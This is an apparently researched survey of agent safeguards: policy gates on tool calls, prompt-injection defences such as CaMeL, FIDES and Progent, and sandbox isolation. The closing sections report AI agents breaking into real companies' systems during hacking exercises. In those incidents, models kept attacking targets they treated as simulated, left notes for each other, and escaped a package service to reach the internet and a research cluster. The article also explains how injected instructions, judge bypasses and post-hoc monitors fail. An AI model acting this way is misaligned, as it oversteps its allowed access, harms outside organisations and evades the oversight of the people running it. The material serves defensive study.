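Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of an airline agent's failures were silent in this way. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They added four gates, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. In a repeat with three times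 as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The gates also made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The difference arose because the gate checked the booking record and did not use the customer's account.

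Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues checked the 161 calls it blocked against the benchmark's reference solution and found that every block was correct. Success rose from 14% to 33% on the 26 tasks where some gate blocked a call, while the change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance. A block did not always lead to success. In one case the agent kept making calls that the gate blocked, and it failed all five attempts.

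*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) shows that the benefit depends on the model. The same airline gate raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54%, but made no clear difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which already succeeded 73% of the time without it. In runs without the gate, Qwen3-235B made a change that the gate would have blocked 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.6-35B. When the smaller model failed, it had usually chosen the wrong flight or payment method in a request that the rules allowed.

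Even with the gate, Qwen3-235B made at least one wrong change to the database in 35% of runs. None of these changes broke the gate's rules. The proportions are similar in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records. Across 2,640 runs of tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed all of them in 91% of runs but fully succeeded in only 67%. About three-quarters of the failures involved no violation, so a gate that perfectly enforced those prohibitions could not have prevented them.

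Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B with a gate that only warned the agent. The gate refused a forbidden change once and gave the reason, but allowed the change if the agent repeated the request. Agents made eight changes this way that still broke the rules, six of them cancellations, typically after pressure from the simulated customer. In one run, the agent called the cancellation a "goodwill gesture". Task success was 49%, not clearly different from the 54% with the strict gate, but only the strict gate prevented every violation.

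Newer models gain less on average because they break fewer rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. With gates, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The gates blocked something in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those. Running time grew by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%. *NOMOS* (2026), which also tested airline gates, found no loss on tasks where the gate never blocked anything.

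### When a gate gets in the way

A gate can also enforce a rule wrongly. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the reference solution makes. Developers can find such mistakes easily by auditing the blocks, because a fixed rule repeats them. Reddy and colleagues' gates also allowed a call whenever the gate itself crashed. That avoids needless blocks in an experiment, but in deployment it would break the condition that every action must pass a working check.

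Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight of these tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, and they traced most of it to a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that gates can make an agent less useful even in a narrow job. The researchers tested an existing set of airline gates that examine a tool call without seeing the conversation, and measured the share of tasks an agent completed in all four attempts. With the gates, this share rose from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's loss came from tasks that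 required changing a booking. It reliably completed 13 of those 26 tasks without the gates, but only 5 with them.

Their alternative is a model-based judge that reads the whole conversation. With it, the three models reached 58%, 78% and 60%, and reliably refused in all 24 tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden. Several of the gains for individual models could be due to chance, but the comparison shows that a gate needs access to the right facts. If a booking is allowed only after the customer has agreed to it, a gate that cannot check for that agreement must either block proper bookings or allow improper ones.

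Kang and colleagues class about two-thirds of the airline's requirements as procedural, such as getting consent or offering insurance, and argue that checks on tool calls alone cannot enforce them. This seems to conflict with the 82% that Hong and colleagues judged enforceable. The two groups divided the policy into requirements differently and made different assumptions about what a developer may change. Hong and colleagues allowed the developer to redesign the software so that a program asks for confirmation and records the answer. The gate can then look up the customer's consent as it would a booking date. This works for a yes-or-no question before a cancellation, but developers cannot script every part of a conversation this way.

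Gates also fail when their records are wrong. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on simulated procurement projects, with a gate that tracked which steps were finished, cancelled or waiting for others. The gated agents completed 98% of projects without a mistake. This fell to 72% when the researchers corrupted the gate's records about 0.8 times per project on average, and to 41% at about two corruptions per project. The timing of error messages also mattered. The smaller model described refused work as finished in 70 of 86 cases when the error message arrived only on its next turn, but never when it arrived immediately.

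How much a gate hinders ordinary work also depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues also tested their software on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, where agents handle banking, travel, messages and office work. When the only defence was repeating the user's request to the model, GPT-4o completed 84% of ordinary tasks, and 14% of attacks succeeded. A strict policy that forbade consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted material cut successful attacks to 0.6% and task completion to 33%. With a finer policy, which checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62% of tasks. The airline gates hindered ordinary work so little partly because they rarely had to block anything a customer legitimately needed.

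### Few actions with clear limits

Industrial control may suit gates even better than customer service. An agent that adjusts a plant's pressure has to name a piece of equipment and a number, and an operator can list the permitted equipment and the safe range beforehand. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) argues that fixed policies are most practical for such actions. It recommends an allowlist of tools for each task, limits on the numbers, and no outgoing messages after the agent has read confidential data. People would review what a policy cannot check, such as the content of reports. The paper also counts terminal commands as easy to specify, which is less convincing because a command's text may reveal little about its effects.

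Aljumaily and colleagues tested prompt injection on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Their strictest gate permitted only the actions that the user's task required. With this gate in place, the 1.5B model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of its 156 runs and the 7B model in 84%, but the gate let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. A plain allowlist of tools let through 42% and 67%, so most of the protection came from checking how the agent used each tool.

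Every attack that passed the strictest gate belonged to one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement about pressure in a report it was allowed to write. The totals are low partly because the gate's permissions match the list that Aljumaily and colleagues used to decide which actions were unauthorised. The results still show that a badly misled agent can cause few forbidden effects, if somebody can write that list.

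The gate did not reduce the models' usefulness. When there were no attacks, the larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without the gate. The smaller model went from 50% to 71% because the gate blocked many of the model's mistakes.

These figures come from real models, but much of the paper rests on simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated attackers who adapt to a defence, fully compromised models, human reviewers who tire, and software that tracks untrusted data. One of their assumptions did not match the real runs. In the simulation, persistent attackers eventually defeated every defence that relied on prompts and detectors, but in the real runs, the larger model never proposed the attacker's action when it had marked-up text and a detector. Because the real attacks were fixed in advance, these runs don't show how well that defence would work against an attacker who had studied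 it.

The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how much more harm a compromised model does when rules are missing. On a ten-point scale, the average harm was 0.7 with a complete policy, 1.6 when each rule was present 80% of the time, and 3.2 at 60%. The exact numbers depend on the researchers' choices, and Aljumaily and colleagues have not tried their recommendations on a working plant.

### How far the evidence reaches

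Gates did best on agents with few tools, structured records and an operator who could list the rules. At the airline, each tool has a known effect, the database contains the facts that most rules depend on, and the company has already written the policy. Without those records, the gate cannot check whether a booking is eligible. Developers have to guess what to forbid if there is no written policy, as Hong and colleagues found when they tried to recover rules from benchmarks that included none.

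The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Hong, Reddy, Zhang, Kang, Palumbo and their colleagues all used τ²-bench's airline policy, with versions of the same 50 tasks, and so did *NOMOS*, so their results partly repeat one another. Language models played the customers and may be more or less devious than real ones. One run of a benchmark cost Hong and colleagues about $80, so they could afford few repetitions and could detect only large differences in task success. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the gates may do worse on new requests.

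Task scores can also miss violations. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail runs without gates and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of these runs received full marks because the final database was correct. A gate that prevents these early lookups enforces the shop's policy but does not raise the score.

Language models also wrote the policy behind 57 of the 126 requirements that Hong and colleagues counted. This did not inflate their main figure, since 59 of the other 69 requirements (86%) were enforceable. But no hospital has confirmed that the medical rules are complete or are the ones it would want.

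## What changes when tasks and tools are open-ended?

Gates worked well at the airline partly because the airline had already written down its rules. Few people have written such rules for general-purpose agents. Of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues surveyed, 55 test general-purpose agents, and none of those gives checkable rules that apply across all the agent's tasks. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents do.

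Of the 55 benchmarks, 38 give the agent no safety rules. Another 14 give only a broad goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The designers rely on common sense, but they disagree about what it requires. To pass MobileSafetyBench, an agent must ask the user every time before it shares private information. To pass MPCI, it must share confidential information in "suitable" social settings and refuse in others, without being told which settings are suitable.

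These counts don't show that checkable rules are impossible for general-purpose agents, because benchmarks reflect what interests researchers, and 20 of the 25 domain-specific ones lack such rules too. The agents' tasks and tools give better reasons for doubt.

### Rules for a task nobody has set yet

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can send email. If the user asks it to send Alice an update, the agent must send an email. If the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the agent doesn't need to send anything, and an attempt to do so may mean that one of the messages contained an injected instruction. A fixed policy on sending email would therefore either block the first task or leave the second open to attack.

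Some rules, such as a cap on daily spending, make sense whatever the task. They can rule out certain disasters, but they don't help decide whether a particular email should go to a particular person.

A developer could use a separate policy for each task, but Hong and colleagues object to both ways they see of getting one. Asking users to spell out precise rules with every request is impractical, and having a model write the rules makes the policy only as reliable as the model. The tools may also be unknown at the start. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that if an agent finds and calls new services as it works, nobody can declare its permissions at deployment.

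### Tools whose effects a gate cannot predict

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, contrast structured calls, such as the airline's refund request, with agents that work a screen, mouse and keyboard. A screen gives an agent access to almost any program, including old ones that offer no other interface. But the effect of a click depends on which window is active, how the page is laid out and what notification has just appeared. Zhu and Cai recommend using structured calls where they are adequate, with the screen as a fallback under the same policy. Without a shared policy, an agent could get round a blocked call by clicking the equivalent button.

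With a command line, the single tool "run this command" covers every program on the machine and every program the agent can write, so the gate would have to determine what each program will do.

Rice's theorem (1953) limits how well any checker can do this. It covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. A similar argument applies to effects such as uploading a file. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever upload the user's files. Given any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then uploads the files. The new program uploads them if and only if P halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, the same impossible task that ruled out a general analysis of Ray's policies.

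The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A gate can still approve the commands it can analyse, such as a request to list a folder, and refuse the rest. But if an agent writes new code all day, the gate may refuse much of its useful work.

Software can block an upload when a program attempts it, without predicting what the program will do. With open-ended tools, developers therefore rely less on judging each action in advance and more on using sandboxes to limit what programs can reach. This protects the user only if programs can't escape the sandbox. Even then, a sandbox that lets an assistant reach the mail server allows the messages an attacker wants as well as the ones its user wants.

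### Six restrictions on the agent

Another option is to limit what untrusted text can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

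| Pattern | What the agent may not do | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | See the results of its actions, which it picks from a fixed list | Nothing by way of those results |
| Plan-then-execute | Add or change tool calls after it has read outside data | Alter the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Let the model that reads a document do anything except return a restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no" | Get the wrong answer for its own document |
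| Dual LLM | Let the model that has tools read outside text, or let the model that reads it use tools | Corrupt a value that ordinary software later passes to a tool |
| Code-then-execute | Depart from a program that it wrote before the data arrived | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | Keep the user's prompt in view while it writes the reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

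The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file classified as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice, but they cannot use the file to get other files sent to a stranger.

Context-minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and then has the model write a reply from the query results.

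By design, all six patterns stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. Among the ten applications they work through, a file-sorting assistant could use any of four patterns, but for a software-engineering agent they suggest only the dual-LLM pattern.

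### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues built the code-then-execute pattern into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, and no outside data, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
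3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second, "quarantined" model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees what it returns.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

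Suppose a user asks the agent to send the quarterly report to the address Maria gives in her latest email. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it, opens the report, and sends the report to that address. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted.

Suppose the email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model reads the instruction but cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. At worst, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address in place of Maria's.

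The labels handle that case, in which separating the two models protects the plan but not the data that passes through it. The address is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the send call, and the report is labeled with a list of people who may read it. The interpreter sends the report if the address belongs to someone on the list, and the policy blocks the call if it belongs to the attacker.

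How much protection the user gets depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar email task with a policy that accepts an untrusted address but requires that no untrusted text has influenced the subject or body. An attacker could perhaps misdirect the message but not write it. A stricter policy could also require a trusted address, but it would block the user's legitimate request because the address comes from an email.

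The guarantee has two gaps. First, information can leak without any labelled value carrying it, for instance when an attacker causes an error and then observes its effects. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind. Second, the model that writes the plan is part of the trusted base. If it misunderstands the request and writes a harmful program without any attacker's help, the labels may not catch the mistake.

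### When the next step depends on a document

Shi and colleagues describe a task that can't be fully planned in advance. A user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week". A planner that has seen only this request can write the first step, which is to find the email, but not the second, which depends on the email's contents. In the example, Alice wants a summary of the user's recent emails posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the following week she might want something else.

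*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what tools return during the run. In the example, one of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. That instruction and Alice's both reach the agent as text that a tool returned, so the restriction that keeps the attacker's out of the plan also keeps out Alice's.

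FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner read outside data but restricts what the agent can do afterward. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES uses a decades-old method of attaching security labels to data and combining the labels when the data are mixed. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted results in named variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading. If the planner opens a variable, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the gate then blocks most consequential actions.

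The planner can also use a quarantined model for a narrower task. Suppose the user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model processes the emails and can output only "true" or "false", which the planner reads. If the output is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading its contents.

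A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence over the plan, and a choice among n options gives at most log₂ n bits. An attacker could therefore invent a meeting but could not turn the task into a bank transfer. Untrusted data still influences the agent's decision, but Costa and colleagues accept this because a single true-or-false value is unlikely to carry an attack.

The same method works on screens. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that covers the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. A quarantined model can report the covered content only as a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. If the task needs free text, the user has to approve it.

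### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings. Adding policy checks to that agent reduced this to 42%, while FIDES with its policies on completed 50%. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policy checks and never against FIDES with its policies on.

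Some of the loss came from GPT-4o handling the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Other failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the policy blocks the agent from scheduling a payment once it has read the file.

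Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. Commercial agents often require a person to approve each consequential action, so the undefended score depends on unlimited human help. When they allowed no approvals, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks. FIDES completed 50%, and Prudentia, their extension of it, completed 59%. Prudentia's planner is given the policy and can take it into account when planning.

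Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trustworthy email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But that approval covers everything in the email, including any instructions an attacker inserted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would spot and stop harmful actions, so their results don't show how often real users would approve a document containing malicious instructions.

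**Progent** instead lets the policy change during the task. For Alice's to-do list, the first policy permits only a search for her email. Once the agent has read the list, a model proposes a wider policy that includes reading recent mail and posting to Slack. After the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new policy with the old one. Progent applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for wider ones. The attacker's instruction would require permission to send email, which would widen the policy and therefore need approval.

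On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task success roughly unchanged. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy change that widened the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. The result therefore depended more on the model that wrote the policies than on the solver's guarantee. When people reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes widened permissions, so the reviewers would have had few to consider during a run.

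### A test made of open-ended tasks

AgentDojo may make defences that depend on an early plan look stronger than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues count more broadly, including any task in which the right actions or answer depend on what the tools return, and put the share at 5% for office work and 44% for banking.

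Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test agents on open-ended tasks. All 60 tasks, which cover shopping, software projects and daily errands, require replanning. Each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

Without a defence or an attack, four models completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, they completed none. Progent's scores ranged from 3% to 25%. Its policy-writing model had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and the errors built up over long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but has a validator that can approve departures from it, did better, with three of the models completing 30–37% of tasks and the fourth 12%.

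CaMeL's score of zero nearly follows from the benchmark's design, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. Its perfect record against attacks on the same benchmark means little for the same reason. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the scores exclude any tasks that a user's approval might have allowed the agents to complete. They deliberately tested four somewhat older models because newer ones had probably seen the standard attack in training.

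A later system, described in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), did much better on the same tasks. It uses data flow control, a method from database research. The wrapper records every tool's inputs and outputs as rows in tables and tracks which rows contributed to each new action. A policy can then require that a value come from a particular source.

In one example, a user wants to buy the same shirt again. The agent looks up past orders, puts the shirt in the basket and opens an email to get a checkout code. The email also contains an advertisement with an instruction for the agent to buy diet pills. If a rule lets the agent add only products from the user's order history, it can add the shirt but not the pills. The agent doesn't need a fixed plan, and it can still read the email.

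With Qwen3-235B, data flow control reached 61% task success on AgentDyn, 6.5 percentage points higher than without a defence, and no attack succeeded. The gain came from the wrapper's error messages, which identify the rule the agent broke and where a permitted value could come from. When Summers and colleagues replaced these messages with a general warning, success fell 10.5 points below the undefended level, and when they ended the task at the first violation, it fell by 36 points.

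| Defence | Test and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 0 |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | – | Roughly unchanged | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 1.7% |
| Data flow control | AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | About 55% | 61% | 0% |

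The last row doesn't show that fixed rules have solved the problem. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the policies separately for each task, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. Some AgentDyn attacks are in the same document as information the agent needs, so no rule about sources can separate the attack from the information. For these, Summers and colleagues use a model-based judge to check whether the text contains instructions to the agent. The data tracking is deterministic, but the zero depends partly on this judge, which can err. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the policies were too strict for one of the five models tested, Kimi K2.5, which completed fewer tasks as a result.

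### How much work can developers restructure?

On an optimistic reading, most tasks only look open-ended. "Deal with my meeting requests" becomes a yes-or-no question and a form to fill in, and an agent can do both without following instructions in an email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of task performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The gains from o1 support this. So do Kolluri and colleagues' results with Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on web pages. Prudentia blocked every attack without requesting approval, and in nearly every comparison it completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, which the injected text often confused.

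Better labels would help too. Costa and colleagues treated a category of data, such as the body of every email, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real mail system can often verify who sent a message, so a company could trust instructions from its own staff. Alice's list would then cause no trouble, unless someone had taken over her account or she had pasted text from a stranger.

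On the pessimistic reading, these designs remove the freedom that makes a general-purpose agent worth having. People want to hand over a task without first working out what it involves. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes the "deepest open problem" for these defences as tasks in which untrusted text must lead to an action. The usual remedy is to ask the user, whom the attacker can then try to deceive. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks developers can make secure.

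The benchmarks cannot show how common such tasks are. The plan depends on content in 6% of AgentDojo's tasks, by one count, and in all of AgentDyn's, but both benchmarks' designers chose the tasks rather than sampling them from what people ask agents to do.

The optimists are probably right about work whose possible steps someone could list in advance, even if the list is long. A more capable planner can write a longer list and use the restricted tools better. But even a very capable planner can't act on an email it isn't allowed to read. If the user wants the agent to follow whatever a document says, and an attacker can write in that document, then a rule based on where data came from can't separate the wanted instructions from the unwanted ones. At present, either the user or a model that can be fooled has to decide which ones the agent should follow.

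## Do sandboxes hold against highly capable agents?

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do only if the programs inside it can't get out. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests the companies had intended to keep offline.

Without a sandbox, an agent that works from the command line has the same permissions as the person who started it, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Using a model to judge the agent's actions is a weak substitute. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got past Claude Code's judge about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the judge blocked the attempt. Rehberger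 and Willison both conclude that unattended agents should run in a sandbox.

### Layers of isolation

A program can open a file or send data only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine's hardware. Most isolation works by restricting the program's requests to the kernel or by giving the program a different kernel.

| Layer | How it limits programs | What has to work | If the agent gains full control inside |
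|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel refuses certain requests, such as opening files outside one folder | The kernel and the list of restrictions | The limits hold unless the agent also controls the kernel |
| Container | The kernel shows a group of programs only their own files, processes and network connections | The kernel, which the container shares with the rest of the machine | The limits hold unless the shared kernel has a usable flaw |
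| User-space kernel | An ordinary program stands in for the kernel and answers most requests itself | The stand-in, and the few kernel functions it still uses | The limits hold unless one of these has a usable flaw |
| Virtual machine | The programs get their own kernel, running on simulated hardware | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the simulated devices | The limits hold even if the agent controls the inner kernel, unless the hypervisor or a device has a usable flaw |
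| Network limits | A firewall or proxy forwards traffic only to permitted destinations | The firewall or proxy, its list, and the services on the list | The limits hold if the firewall or proxy runs outside the sandbox |

Developers often stack these layers, so it matters which component enforces each limit. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. According to Anthropic, two of them run outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent took over everything inside. The other four depend on that kernel, so an agent that controlled it could switch them off. Anthropic kept those four minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation.

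Every useful sandbox also has openings. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a security company's account of its own test, lists what people usually want from a virtual machine: to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and give the agent some network access. Each of these requires software outside the virtual machine to handle data from inside it, and that software becomes part of the trusted base.

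### Three products

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs code on the company's servers, in a container with a user-space kernel called gVisor. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so an escape from the container would threaten Anthropic's servers and its other customers. This setup protects the user's computer, but files last only for the session, and the agent cannot work on the user's files where they are stored.

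Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and uses the operating system's isolation tools to sandbox programs. Anthropic reports that this sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Sandboxed programs can read files outside the project folder but can write only inside it, and they have no network access by default. Keeping those outside files private therefore depends largely on the network limit.

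Such limits protect users only once they are in force. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user consented to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's answer.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can reach only its own settings and the folder that the user selects. Users can also stop the agent from changing or deleting files there. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released tools with a similar design in November 2026. In these tools, the agent's code runs inside the sandbox, and a proxy adds the necessary keys to permitted requests without showing them to the agent.

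Anthropic has since moved some of Cowork's connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. Some of these could not run inside it because they have to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. The company now treats the connectors it moved like any other software a user might install, and the sandbox no longer limits what they do.

A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the people who are supposed to monitor it. A company's security software can detect that Cowork is running, but not what it does inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

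### A boundary left open

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

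Claude did not have to break through a boundary in any of them. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, supplied the environment. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither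 had noticed the break-in.

The search had missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases of similar severity.

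In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its protection had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment correctly. Nobody had checked before each test that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could step in during the test. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests run with its own sandbox software and found no case in which a model had broken the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

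The models' own judgement was a poor second layer of defence. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript.

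Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that Claude Code's judge would have blocked two of them. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. However, monitors that review the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A second layer of defence therefore adds little protection if the agent can lead it into the same mistake.

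All four incidents happened in hacking exercises, with the models' usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### A shared service with unknown flaws

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that the company had already tested. The escape happened during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled its network access separately. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and many to work without internet access.

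But agents often have to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The service could download packages from the internet so that the agents didn't have to.

This arrangement put one large program within reach of both the agents and the internet. It also connected runs that OpenAI wanted to keep apart, because many of them shared a login and files stayed in the service after a run ended. In May, agents began leaving notes there for one another, using the login OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw. Later that month, agents found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet.

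| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Responders traced the activity to a test but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Security staff took the service offline, revoked logins and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
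| 8 July | Got back onto the internet through another unknown flaw | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data | – |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect them to the Hugging Face break-in and disclose it |

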